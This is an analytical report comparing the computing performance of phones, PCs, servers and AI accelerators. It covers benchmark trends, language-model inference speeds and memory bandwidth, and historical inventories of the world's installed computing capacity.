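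If phone throughput grows by 15% a year and server throughput by 34%, the ratio of server to phone throughput doubles about every four and a half years. The two rates come from different benchmarks, but no plausible correction for that difference would make them equal.

Most of the servers' extra growth came from using more power. The power limit for AMD's top processor rose from 225 W to 500 W over those five years, so throughput per watt improved by only about 14% a year, close to the rate for Apple's phones.

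No phone has an official SPECrate score, but a rough upper limit can be estimated from other results. Apple's 18-core M5 Pro scored 82.7 in the 2026 suite. The M5 Max, also with 18 cores, scores 2.3 times as high as the A20 Pro in Geekbench 6, which understates the advantage of extra cores. The A20 Pro would therefore probably score no more than about 36 in SPECrate, even while cool. The best server in the early results scored 1,270, at least 35 times as high. It ran 768 threads, which takes more than one processor, so the lead per processor is perhaps half as large.

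PassMark's overall score, CPU Mark, is a poor substitute for SPECrate for large chips. In PassMark's *CPU Benchmarks* (2024), AMD's 48-core EPYC 9454 scored 95,495, while its 64-core EPYC 9534 from the same generation scored 93,884. AMD's 24-core Threadripper 7960X nearly matched a 64-core chip from 2020. The 16-core 9950X3D scored 72,065, three-quarters of the 48-core server chip's score, which overstates its relative throughput on work that divides well among cores.

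### The same core with more power

Phone and desktop chips usually differ in design, manufacturing and power budget at once. A few core designs appear in more than one segment, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of power.

The cleanest comparison is of AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, because the whole chip is identical in a thin Asus device, the ROG Flow Z13, and a small HP workstation. HotHardware's *Intel Core Ultra X9 Panther Lake Outguns AMD’s Strix Halo* gives the chip's Geekbench scores in the Asus as 2,990 in single-core and 21,269 in multi-core. In the HP, which can cool it better, the chip scored 3,134 and 23,849, which is 5% higher in single-core and 12% higher in multi-core.

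Apple's chips cover a wider range of power. According to 凤凰网, the fast cores in the A19 Pro phone chip share their design with those in the M5 laptop chip. Their Geekbench 6 scores are:

| Chip | Cores | Single-core | Multi-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| A19 Pro (iPhone 17 Pro Max) | 6 | 3,905 | 10,080 |
| M5 (laptop) | 10 | 4,288 | 17,926 |
| M5 Max (laptop) | 18 | about 4,300 | about 29,000 |

The M5's single-core score is 10% higher than the phone's, and the M5 Max's is almost the same as the M5's. Most of the 10% comes from the peak clock, which is 4.26 GHz in the phone and 4.61 GHz in the M5 Max. The multi-core score rises by 78% from the phone to the M5 and by another 62% from the M5 to the M5 Max. These gains come from both more cores and more power to run them, so they don't show the effect of power alone, but they match the example of equal cores under different power budgets. If this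 pattern holds, a Mac with the A20 Pro's cores should score about 10% higher in single-core than the phone with that chip.

Arm sells its Cortex-X925 core design to makers of both phone and PC chips. MediaTek's Dimensity 9400 phone chip has one of these cores, and Nvidia's new RTX Spark PC chip has ten, plus ten smaller cores. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX Spark Geekbench scores just leaked* reports scores of 2,593 in single-core and 23,424 in multi-core for the 20-core version. It does not give the Geekbench version, but the scores it lists for competing chips match Geekbench 6.

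The RTX Spark's single-core score of 2,593 more likely comes from Geekbench 7 than from Geekbench 6. 凤凰网's comparison implies that the Dimensity 9400, a phone chip with the same core, scores about 2,280 in version 7, or roughly 2,700 in version 6. If 2,593 were a version 6 score, Nvidia's PC chip would be slower than the phone chip. If it is a version 7 score, the PC chip is 14% faster in single-core and three times as fast in multi-core, similar to the gap between Apple's phone and laptop chips. The listing may also come from an unfinished chip.

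A score from a single device can be misleading. La Rocco's test of the same phone chip, the Dimensity 9400, in an Oppo phone gave only 2,148 in Geekbench 6, which is lower than the chip's score in version 7. Every chip with reliable scores in both versions scores higher in version 6, so the Oppo phone probably limited its processor's performance.

Some chips are sold for both desktops and servers. HotHardware notes that AMD's EPYC 4585PX server chip is the desktop Ryzen 9 9950X3D under another name. A small server may therefore be no faster than a good desktop, and the very large throughput gap applies only to the large server chips.

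### The average PC

Scores of the fastest chips show the best performance a buyer can get, while PassMark's yearly averages are closer to the performance of the computers people use. Anyone can run PerformanceTest on a Windows PC and upload the result, and PassMark updates a chart of average CPU Marks every two weeks. According to Club386's *Average CPU performance falls for first time in over 20 years* (2025), the average rose 9.5% for desktops and 13.9% for laptops in 2024.

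In February 2025, PassMark's average CPU score fell for the first time since its chart began in 2004. The 2025 average at that point was 0.5% lower than 2024's for desktops and 3.4% lower for laptops. ITdaily (2025) also reports a 5.7% drop for servers. The FPS Review's *PassMark Reports Its First Yearly Drop in Average CPU Performance Since 2004* mistakenly swaps the desktop and laptop figures.

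The chart compared 41 days of 2025 with the whole of 2024. People who buy a computer in January may differ from those who buy one in November, so the mix of buyers can change during the year. PassMark replied, according to Notebookcheck, that it could not recall such an effect at the start of earlier years. The objection is still reasonable, because a rise of 10% a year would normally hide a weak January, and a modest change in the mix would be enough to cancel that rise and cause a drop.

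Chance alone cannot explain the drop in the laptop average. By then PassMark had about 25,000 laptop results for 2025. For all of 2024 it had 101,316, with an average score of 14,632, according to Tom's Hardware's *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance* (2025). Even if the standard deviation of individual scores equalled the average, the random error in the 2025 figure would be only about 0.6%. The desktop drop of 0.5% is within an error of that size, but the laptop drop is several times larger.

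A large sample does not correct for who takes part, and participation had probably changed. PassMark received about 48,000 desktop results in those 41 days, or nearly 1,200 a day, compared with about 500 a day in 2024. The rate of laptop results also more than doubled. Either many new kinds of user ran the test early in 2025 or PassMark counts results differently while the year is in progress, and in both cases the two averages describe different groups.

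A change in the mix of machines sampled can lower the average score even if every chip improves. Suppose half the laptops in a sample are cheap models that score 10,000 and half are expensive models that score 20,000, for an average of 15,000. A year later, both types score 2% higher, but cheap models make up 57% of the sample. The average is then 14,586, or 2.8% lower.

Tom's Guide's *New benchmark shows CPUs are getting slower for the first time* (2025) reports PassMark's suggestions that people were buying cheaper hardware, Windows 11 was slower, or unwanted preinstalled software was using processor time. The first would change the mix of machines tested, whereas the other two would lower the scores of unchanged chips. Comparing the same chip's average in different years could separate these explanations, but the averages drift for other reasons too. In PassMark's *List of Benchmarked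 CPUs* (2020), AMD's Threadripper PRO 3995WX scored 88,731. Four years later its average was 83,697, a drop of 6%, while the closely related 3990X stayed within 0.1% of its old score.

No outlet seems to have reported full-year averages for 2025 or 2026, so the early drop is still provisional. TechSpot (2025) also notes that the chart combines results from versions 5 to 11 of PerformanceTest. Full-year averages would still cover only Windows users who chose to run a benchmark, and would leave out Apple's computers, which have had some of the fastest cores.

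Sales figures suggest that the average desktop has been ageing in 2026. *Amazon sold 60% fewer CPUs than a year ago* (Sims, 2026) reports that Amazon's US site sold about 26,100 desktop processors in January 2026, down from 63,840 a year earlier. AI data centres had taken up so much memory production that new modules became expensive, so many people who build their own PCs chose older processors that work with cheaper, older memory. Amazon sold nearly twice as many Ryzen 7 5800X chips, a 2020 design, as in the previous January.

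These figures cover only processors sold separately by one shop, not laptops or ready-made PCs. But TechRadar's *CPU shipments fall as consumers pay the cost for price rises* (2026) reports a similar pattern across the whole market. In the second quarter of 2026, desktop processor shipments fell by more than 20% from a year earlier, according to Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor sales. Server processor shipments rose by 20%.

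The average desktop is probably improving more slowly than the best one, while data centres are adding new processors. The gap between the average desktop and the average server can therefore widen even in a year when neither the best desktop chip nor the best server chip improves.

### Flagship and budget phones

The gap in scores between the best and cheapest phones is larger than any gap between the best phone and the best desktop. Geekbench (2025) lists an uploaded result of 223 points in single-core and 827 in multi-core for the Samsung Galaxy A12s, a budget phone from 2021. The A20 Pro's Geekbench 6 scores are 21 and 15 times as high.

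This difference reflects both price and five years of progress. If Apple's phones had also improved by 13.6% a year before 2022, its best phone in 2021 would have scored about 2,500, or 11 times as much as the A12s. Most of the difference therefore comes from price. The A12s has eight Cortex-A55 cores, a small design that Arm introduced in 2017 and that makers of cheap phones kept using for years. These cores run instructions strictly in order. The four-core desktop from 2017, which has a single-core score of 1,493, is nearly seven times as fast as the A12s.

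A single upload from an old phone may also be unusually low, for example if battery-saving mode was on. But uploaded scores probably overstate the speed of the typical phone, because people who run benchmarks tend to be enthusiasts with expensive models. Both errors are small compared with an 11-fold gap.

Because phones' scores vary so widely, the average phone's speed depends more on which phones people buy than on yearly chip improvements. Suppose 20% of phones in use score 3,500 and the rest score 500, for an average of 1,100. If the share of fast phones rises to 25% and no chip improves, the average rises 13.6% to 1,250, as much as the score of Apple's best chip rises in a typical year.

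## Measurements of language models on phones and in data centres

Geekbench and SPEC mostly test the CPU, which does little of the computation in an AI data centre. Running a language model tests the rest of the chip, especially its memory. Both phones and data-centre machines run language models, so this test offers the most direct comparison of their AI performance. No published study seems to have tracked both over several hardware generations with the same model, so the comparison has to combine a simple theory with separate sets of measurements.

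### Prefill and decoding

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training. To run the model, a chip multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text. In the first stage, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

In prefill, the chip can load a block of weights once and use it for every token in the prompt, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. In decoding, it has to load the weights again for each token, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory.

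Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe the two limits with a standard formula, the roofline model:

speed = the smaller of peak arithmetic speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Cai and colleagues found that the NPU in a Xiaomi 15, a phone from 2024, reached about 8 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and read main memory directly at 39.7 GB/s. At these rates, memory limits any job that does fewer than about 200 operations per byte. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs one multiplication and one addition, so decoding does about 4 operations per byte, and memory bandwidth holds it to about 2% of the NPU's peak speed. Prefill with a 256-token prompt does about 1,000 operations per byte, well above the threshold.

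The phone's CPU cores read memory faster, at 57 to 60 GB/s. Decoding at that rate takes about 0.24 trillion operations per second, and Cai and colleagues measured a CPU peak of just under 0.4 trillion. The CPU can therefore compute fast enough for decoding, even though the NPU's peak is about 20 times as high.

### A ceiling on decoding speed

For each new token, the chip has to read every weight, which takes at least as long as the size of the model divided by the memory bandwidth. It follows that

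tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ model size in bytes.

A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each takes up 4 GB. Memory bandwidth limits a phone with 80 GB/s to 20 tokens per second on this model and a data-centre accelerator with 3 TB/s to 750, and adding arithmetic units would not raise either limit.

Measured speeds can come close to the ceiling set by memory bandwidth. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 7 billion weights, which takes up roughly 4 GB, on the Xiaomi 15. The measured bandwidth of 60 GB/s gives a ceiling of 15 tokens per second, and the CPU reached 13.2. This kind of memory has a rated peak of 77 GB/s or more, which would give a ceiling of at least 19, so a ceiling calculated from rated bandwidth is somewhat too high.

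The chip also has to reread the key-value cache, where it keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache of Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, takes up 0.54 GB after about 4,000 tokens. This lowers the phone's maximum speed from 20 tokens per second to just under 18. After 128,000 tokens the cache would take up 17 GB, four times as much as the weights. Most phones could not store it, and a phone that could would generate fewer than 4 tokens per second.

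Some models are faster than their size suggests because they use only some of their weights for each token. Mixtral has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion for each one. Its maximum speed depends on the smaller number, but the whole model still has to fit in memory, which would take 23 GB at 4 bits per weight.

Data centres have another advantage, since they can serve many users at once. The chip reads the weights once and generates a token for each user, although every user has a separate cache. With *n* users,

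total tokens per second ≤ *n* × bandwidth ÷ (size of weights + *n* × size of one cache).

The 3 TB/s accelerator could serve 32 users with the 4 GB model and a 0.54 GB cache for each user, generating about 4,500 tokens per second in total, or 140 per user. A phone usually has one user and would generate just under 18 tokens per second. The accelerator has 37.5 times the phone's bandwidth but would generate about 260 times as many tokens per second.

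A few data-centre chips hold the model weights in on-chip memory. The essay *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai* gives a bandwidth of 150 TB/s for one such chip, Groq's LPU. This memory takes up a lot of chip area, so each chip stores little and a large model needs many chips.

### Why TOPS is a poor guide

A TOPS rating measures only arithmetic speed, so it is almost irrelevant to decoding. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested the Hailo-10H, an NPU module rated at 40 TOPS, in a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. It generated 6.9 tokens per second with a model of 1.5 billion weights. This takes about 0.02 trillion operations per second, or one two-thousandth of the rating. Hailo publishes nearly the same speed for this model, so poor installation did not cause the low speed. The researchers identify the module's memory bandwidth as the main bottleneck.

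Even prefill runs well below the processor's peak speed. A model with 1.5 billion weights needs about 3 billion operations per token, so the Xiaomi 15's NPU could in theory process about 2,650 tokens per second with 16-bit numbers. The fastest software that Cai and colleagues tried on that phone reached 1,219 tokens per second.

The same NPU reached 16 TOPS with 8-bit numbers in Cai and colleagues' test, twice its 16-bit figure. Tummalapalli and colleagues list a rating of 45 TOPS for the NPU in the Galaxy S24 Ultra, which is a generation older than the Xiaomi's, so the newer NPU reached only about a third of the older one's rating. Vendors do not always state which precision their ratings assume, and they may also count operations differently. Cai and colleagues' test may not have reached the hardware's full speed, but it is unlikely to have missed two-thirds of it.

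Data-centre ratings have similar problems. Nvidia advertises up to 50 petaflops, or 50,000 trillion operations per second, for its Rubin GPU. This is a "sparse" figure for 4-bit arithmetic, so it counts operations the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. For an earlier Nvidia chip, the B200, SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the "dense" figure of 9 petaflops, which excludes skipped operations.

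Apple's TOPS ratings overstate the progress of its phone chips in 2023 and understate it afterwards. Apple advertised 17 TOPS for its 2022 phone chip, the A16, and 35 for the A17 Pro a year later. Much of that jump probably came from counting 8-bit instead of 16-bit operations, because Apple rated the M3, a laptop chip of the same generation, at 18. The phone figure has stayed near 35 since then, but by 2025 Apple's phones had 50% more memory bandwidth than in 2023, and their GPUs had gained matrix units, which an NPU rating leaves out.

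### Twenty essays in a row

In March 2026, Tummalapalli and colleagues published a test of how well phones sustain their speed. They used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small Alibaba model, with 4-bit weights. Each device sat idle for ten minutes at about 22 °C, then generated a long essay on consciousness 20 times, with one second between runs. The model stayed in memory throughout. The phones ran it on their GPUs because the software did not use their NPUs.

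| Device | Fastest run (tokens/s) | Settled speed (tokens/s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | 42% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15% |
| Laptop with Nvidia RTX 4050, on battery | 138.9 | 131.7 | 5% |
| Raspberry Pi with Hailo-10H | 6.9 | 6.9 | about 0% |

The iPhone slowed within three runs, by about 40% according to Tummalapalli and colleagues' summary and about 27% according to their discussion. The lower figure fits their detailed results better, since the speed steadied only after the fourth run. The phone averaged 25.0 tokens per second over runs 3 to 16 and settled at 23.7 in the last four, when iOS reported its "Hot" state. The test took about 11 minutes.

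This 42% loss of speed is much larger than the 20 to 26% that Apple's later phones lost in a long gaming test. By the cube rule, it would mean power fell by about 80%, which seems too much for a phone with a peak of roughly 10 W. The GPU may have reached its lowest usable voltage, where the cube rule no longer holds, but the researchers could not check because iOS does not let apps read the chip's power.

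The Galaxy slowed down less partly because the researchers had set it up to stay cool, keeping its screen off and feeding it the prompt in small pieces. In earlier runs without these precautions, the phone got so hot that Android forced the GPU down to its minimum frequency. Even with the precautions, the last run was 22% slower than the fastest.

The laptop was 3.4 times as fast as the iPhone when both ran at peak speed and 5.6 times as fast once the phone was hot. An AI agent that worked in the background for an hour would run at the phone's sustained speed.

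### Phone NPUs in 2026

Cai and colleagues ran five frameworks on four phones with Snapdragon chips from 2023 to 2025. A framework is the software that loads a model and divides the work between the parts of the chip. They cooled each phone before testing it, so their results show peak speed. On the OnePlus 15, with the same Qwen model and 256 tokens in each stage, they measured:

| Part of the chip | Framework | Prefill (tokens/s) | Energy per prefill token | Decoding (tokens/s) | Energy per decoded token |
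|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | llama.cpp | 300 | 15 mJ | 55.7 | 97 mJ |
| GPU | llama.cpp | 755 | 11 mJ | 50.3 | 140 mJ |
| NPU | GENIE | 1,464 | 5.6 mJ | 23.0 | 320 mJ |
| NPU | llama.cpp | 115 | 76 mJ | 33.3 | 160 mJ |

With GENIE, Qualcomm's own framework, the NPU was almost five times as fast as the CPU in prefill and used about a third of the energy. In decoding, it was less than half as fast and used more than three times the energy.

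Whether the CPU or the NPU is better therefore depends on the request. At these speeds, a request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer would take 5.1 seconds on the CPU and 5.0 on the NPU, but the NPU would use about 50% more energy. Using the NPU for prefill and the CPU for decoding would take 2.5 seconds and use less energy than either processor alone, if the handover took no time or energy.

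Slow memory access only partly explains the NPU's weakness in decoding. The CPU also sends the NPU its instructions, and generating one token takes about 533 operations. Many of these need only 1 to 3 microseconds of computing, but each round trip between CPU and NPU takes 20 to 30 microseconds. If every operation needed its own round trip, the trips would add 11 to 16 milliseconds per token, almost as long as the CPU takes to generate a token by itself (18 milliseconds). NPU software also has to reserve space for the longest conversation it might handle, and does some of the work for that length even when the conversation is short. Cai and colleagues found that enlarging this space from 16 to 4,096 tokens slowed decoding by 20 to 24%.

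The choice of framework mattered even more. In prefill, GENIE was 12.7 times as fast as llama.cpp on the same NPU. The researchers found in the source code that llama.cpp used only the NPU's vector unit, although the matrix unit has 24 times the peak speed with 16-bit numbers. MNN, a framework from Alibaba, reached about half of GENIE's speed because it ran part of each layer on the CPU and lost time moving data between the CPU and the NPU.

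Storing the models' intermediate results as 16-bit whole numbers also made GENIE more than twice as fast with two Llama models. This raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4.7% for one model and 20.7% for the other, so some of the fastest NPU results come from slightly worse models.

Li, Qi and Chen (2026), in *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster*, ran four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on one phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip, using only llama.cpp. In prefill, the NPU took 1.27 to 1.62 times as long as the CPU for the main matrix multiplications. In decoding, it was 1.05 to 1.2 times as fast as the CPU overall.

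The idle matrix unit can explain the prefill result, but not the decoding result. Cai and colleagues also ran the same Llama model of 3 billion weights in llama.cpp on a phone with the 8 Gen 3 chip, the Xiaomi 14. They measured 17.1 tokens per second on the CPU and 3.9 on the NPU. The two teams used different versions of llama.cpp and assigned the work to CPU cores differently. Either difference could affect the results, but neither paper settles the question.

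Both teams found that NPUs can waste energy. In Li and colleagues' test, running the whole model on the NPU drained the battery 22% faster than using the CPU alone when the prompt was about 320 tokens long, and 51% faster when it was about 1,280. Some of the waste comes from poor default settings. Cai and colleagues estimated that changing how the CPU waits for the NPU, when the NPU sleeps and how fast the CPU runs would cut GENIE's energy use by about 53%. On the OnePlus 15, this would bring decoding down to about 150 mJ per token, still 1.5 times what the CPU uses. In another test, lowering the CPU's frequency halved its energy use and reduced its speed by only 13%, so tuning would not necessarily close the gap.

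### Few phones, small models and changing software

Two studies ran the same model with the MLC-LLM framework on phones with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip, but one measured prompt processing 47 times as fast as the other. Tummalapalli and colleagues found that a Galaxy S24 Ultra took 91 seconds to process a prompt of about 275 tokens, or 3 tokens per second. Cai and colleagues measured 142 tokens per second on a Xiaomi 14. Tummalapalli and colleagues attribute their slow result to their cautious settings and the framework, not the chip.

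The iPhone decoded 2.3 times as fast as the Galaxy once both phones had settled, but this lead may also be mostly due to software. With MNN on the CPU, the Xiaomi reached 45.7 tokens per second while cool, faster than the iPhone's best run. A ranking of phone makers based on the sustained-load test would be unreliable.

Differences this large can hide years of hardware progress. If phone chips improved by 20% a year, they would take 14 years to become 12.7 times faster, which is the gap between GENIE and llama.cpp. A new release of llama.cpp that used the matrix unit could produce much of that gain on phones people already own.

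The phone tests also cover very little of the market. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested one unit of each device with one prompt, so they cannot tell whether their iPhone 16 Pro ran unusually hot. The detailed NPU tests covered only Qualcomm chips, and none of these studies included a cheap phone. The models had 1 to 8 billion weights, because larger ones would not fit or would run too slowly, and models of that size are much less capable than the best ones in data centres. When a phone and a data centre both generate 20 tokens per second, the phone's output is therefore less valuable.

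### Growth in bandwidth and memory

Rated memory bandwidth doesn't depend on software, and the ceiling formula converts it into a maximum decoding speed. Apple's phone chips up to 2025 move 8 bytes per memory transfer, so the A16's 6,400 million transfers per second give 51 GB/s. The figure for the A20 Pro assumes the reported 50% gain over the A19 Pro. Nvidia is the source for Rubin, and SemiAnalysis is the source for the other Nvidia chips.

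| Year | Apple phone chip | Bandwidth | Phone's memory | Nvidia accelerator | Bandwidth | Memory | Bandwidth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A16 | 51 GB/s | 6 GB | H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 80 GB | 65 |
| 2024 | A18 Pro | 60 GB/s | 8 GB | H200 | 4,800 GB/s | 141 GB | 80 |
| 2025 | A19 Pro | 77 GB/s | 12 GB | B200 | 8,000 GB/s | 180 GB | 104 |
| 2026 | A20 Pro | about 115 GB/s | | Rubin | 22,000 GB/s | 288 GB | about 190 |

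From 2022 to 2026, bandwidth grew by about 22% a year in the phones and 60% a year in the accelerators. Without the last increase, which was unusually large for both, the rates are 14% and 34%. Accelerator bandwidth grew more than twice as fast in either case, and its ratio to phone bandwidth nearly tripled over the four years. By contrast, phone CPUs overtook desktop CPUs in single-thread speed during the same period.

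Memory size did not diverge as clearly. From 2022 to 2025 it grew by 26% a year in Apple's best phones and 31% a year in Nvidia's accelerators. But phone memory grows in occasional large steps. Apple's Pro phones already had 6 GB in 2020, so their growth from 2020 to 2025 was only 15% a year. The four phones in Cai and colleagues' study, from 2023 to 2025, all had 16 GB.

Memory capacity has grown faster than memory bandwidth in Apple's phones. The A16 could read all 6 GB of its phone's memory 8.5 times per second, while the A19 Pro can read its phone's 12 GB only 6.4 times per second. If developers fill the extra memory with larger models, decoding will be slower on the newer phone. In Nvidia's accelerators, bandwidth has grown faster than capacity, raising the number of full memory reads per second from 42 for the H100 to 76 for Rubin.

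The measured speeds of phones have grown at about the same rate as their bandwidth. In Cai and colleagues' results, the fastest decoding speed for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 11.7 tokens per second on the 2023 phone to 14.6 and 16.8 on the two 2025 phones, or 12 to 20% a year. Prefill speed on the NPU with the MLLM framework grew by 15 to 20% a year. Three generations are too few for a firm trend, and the fastest decoding framework varied between phones.

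### The Inference Performance Index

Bandwidth alone is not enough to compare data-centre chips, because large models run on many chips at once. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI computing, published a broader measure of performance in inference, the running of a trained model. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines arithmetic speed with memory and the communication between chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that improvements in inference can be much larger than a chip's floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) suggest.

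The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Agents work this way when they reread a long history of files and earlier steps before each small action.

Such a long history makes memory size important. By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache of Llama 3 70B would take up about 86 GB for one request of this length. An H100, with 80 GB, could not hold it, and an H200 could hold only one such cache. The 140 GB of weights would have to sit on other chips, so the speed of the links between chips matters too. Newer models can shrink the cache by a factor of about ten, but memory size still matters. The much smaller Llama 3 8B would still need 34 GB for its cache,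 so no current phone could run this test without compressing the cache.

In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the performance of the H200. Memory bandwidth explains only a small part of the difference, since Nvidia's chips of the GB300's generation have about 1.7 times as much as the H200. Most of the rest probably comes from the GB300's doubled memory, the fast links between the 72 GPUs in a rack, and support for 4-bit arithmetic.

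Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to estimates of chip sales. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total capacity of AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold for agent work but 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations. The 90% range for the 4.6-fold figure is 4.2 to 5.1, which reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind vendors had shipped.

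That range does not cover errors in the index itself. The index leaves out software, and when Epoch AI checked it with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half its modelled speed. If real systems fall short of their modelled speed by the same factor on every chip, the growth rates will still be correct. If the software for the newest chips is less mature, as often happens, the index overstates recent growth, and some of the capacity it counts will become available only as the software improves.

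The next step should be smaller. In Epoch AI's model, a GPU from the coming Rubin generation has 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. That is less than the increase in bandwidth, probably because both GPUs have 288 GB of memory. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as much agent throughput per unit of energy as the previous generation. Both figures could be right only if a Rubin GPU used less than a quarter of a GB300's power, which is very unlikely, so Nvidia's figure probably describes a favourable workload.

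## Counts of the world's installed computing capacity

The world's total computing capacity depends on how many machines people own as well as how fast each one is. Phones are far slower than AI accelerators but outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. An inventory takes both into account. The researcher lists the types of device, estimates how many of each are in use and how fast each one is, and calculates

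installed capacity = sum over all device types of (units in use × performance per unit).

### Where the two factors are uncertain

Chip companies rarely publish how many units they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI estimates sales of AI accelerators. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides revenue by an estimated average price. For Amazon, it starts from the size of two large data centres, partly measured from satellite images. For Huawei, it uses outside estimates, which for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). The lowest estimate may cover only chips made entirely in China.

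Total sales exceed the number of units in use, because some machines break or go unused. Device lifespan affects installed capacity much more for phones than for AI accelerators. If people buy the same number of phones every year and each year's phones are 15% faster, installed capacity is 47% higher when phones last five years than when they last three. If the capacity sold instead grows 2.5-fold each year, as it has recently for AI accelerators, the same change in lifespan adds only 6%, because most of the stock is new.

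Performance per unit is uncertain even for a known chip. Published ratings of Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the variant. Peak ratings also overstate what software achieves, as the tests of language models on phones showed.

Researchers can also estimate capacity by multiplying the money buyers spent by the performance each dollar bought. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) does this for each year's GPU sales and then removes the GPUs that have probably failed. Its best guess is 4.0 × 10^21 32-bit operations per second, with a range from 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21. The best guess assumes that GPUs last six years on average, the low estimate assumes three, and the high estimate assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still works. The three cases also use different estimates of market size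 and price, so lifespan explains only part of the range.

### The world's computers from 1986 to 2007

Martin Hilbert, a communication researcher, and Priscila López made the most complete inventory, estimating the world's capacity to store, communicate and compute information in 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007 (Hilbert and López, 2011). Their follow-up article, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (2012), explains the method, which drew on more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them on computing.

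These counts separate general-purpose computers, whose users decide what to run, from application-specific ones, which do a fixed job inside another machine. The first group contains personal computers, game consoles, phones, servers, supercomputers and pocket calculators.

To add up the capacity of different kinds of computers, Hilbert and López used a single unit, millions of instructions per second (MIPS), as measured by Dhrystone 1.1, a small benchmark from the 1980s. They converted the ratings of supercomputers and GPUs, which makers give in floating-point operations, to MIPS. They chose the unit mainly because data on old machines were available in it. They rejected SPEC scores because SPEC keeps replacing its suites, which breaks the series. They concede that MIPS can favour some processor designs over others. MIPS also doesn't measure improvements in software, so a computer that sorts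 a list twice as fast because of a new algorithm counts the same as before.

By this measure, the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and capacity had grown by 58% a year since 1986. The 2012 article gives 61% for the same period. The rates probably differ because the 58% rate is per person. The 2011 paper also states that capacity per person doubled every 18 months, or nearly 59% growth a year.

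The totals support this explanation. In 1986 all the computers in the inventory had a combined capacity of 730 × 10^12 instructions per second, and general-purpose machines had 41% of it, or about 3.0 × 10^14. Their capacity grew to 6.4 × 10^18 over the next 21 years, or 61% a year. The world's population grew by about 1.4% a year over the same period, so capacity per person grew by about 59% a year (1.61 ÷ 1.014 ≈ 1.59). The growth rates for application-specific computers, 83% in the first paper and 86% in the second, differ by about the same factor.

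Anyone projecting the world's total should therefore use 61%. Over twenty years, using 58% would give a result about 30% lower.

### Installed and effective capacity

Most computers are idle most of the time, so Hilbert and López also calculated "effective gross capacity", which multiplies each device's installed capacity by the share of the day people use it. Over the two decades, effective capacity was between 6% and 9% of installed capacity. The last column below shows how long each type of device is estimated to have run, assuming the overall share was 7.5% in 2007.

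| Device | Share of installed capacity, 2007 | Share of effective capacity, 2007 | Implied use per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% | 1.4 hours |
| Game consoles | 25% | 20% | 1.4 hours |
| Phones and handheld organisers | 6% | 13% | 3.9 hours |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% | 6.6 hours |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% | 24 hours |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% | almost none |

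Servers and supercomputers together had about half as much installed capacity as phones, but slightly more effective capacity, because they serve many users and work through queues of jobs, whereas a PC is idle when its owner isn't using it. The four largest groups ranked in the same order by both measures because PCs and consoles had such a large lead.

In notes on the world's computing compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2014, Naik assigns 0.3% of installed capacity to calculators and 0.03% to supercomputers. These two shares must be swapped, since supercomputers with only 0.03% would have had to run for about 240 hours a day to reach 4% of effective capacity. The 6.4 × 10^18 figure is installed capacity, though Naik describes it as computation actually done. The machines in use had a capacity of only about 4 to 6 × 10^17.

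Even the effective figures overstate how much computing phones did, because they measure how long people used a device, not how hard its processor worked. Hilbert and López point out that this favours devices that are mostly idle while in use, such as phones, over supercomputers. If phones in 2007 used 10% of their capacity while in use, and servers used 30% of theirs while running, phones would have done less than half as much computing as servers. Hilbert and López could not correct for this because no worldwide statistics on processor load existed.

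### The chips inside other machines

The world's combined computing capacity grew from 730 × 10^12 instructions per second in 1986 to 196 × 10^18 in 2007, about 81% a year. General-purpose computers held about 3% of the 2007 total. The other 97% came from three kinds of application-specific chip: GPUs, microcontrollers (the small processors in cars and microwave ovens) and signal processors (in modems, cameras and phones). Microcontrollers had the largest share until the mid-1990s, and GPUs have had it since.

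The 97% figure is probably too low, because the inventory left out many simpler chips. It also depends heavily on converting a GPU's floating-point operations into instructions. Most programs cannot keep a GPU's many cores busy, so a converted GPU instruction is worth less to them than a CPU instruction.

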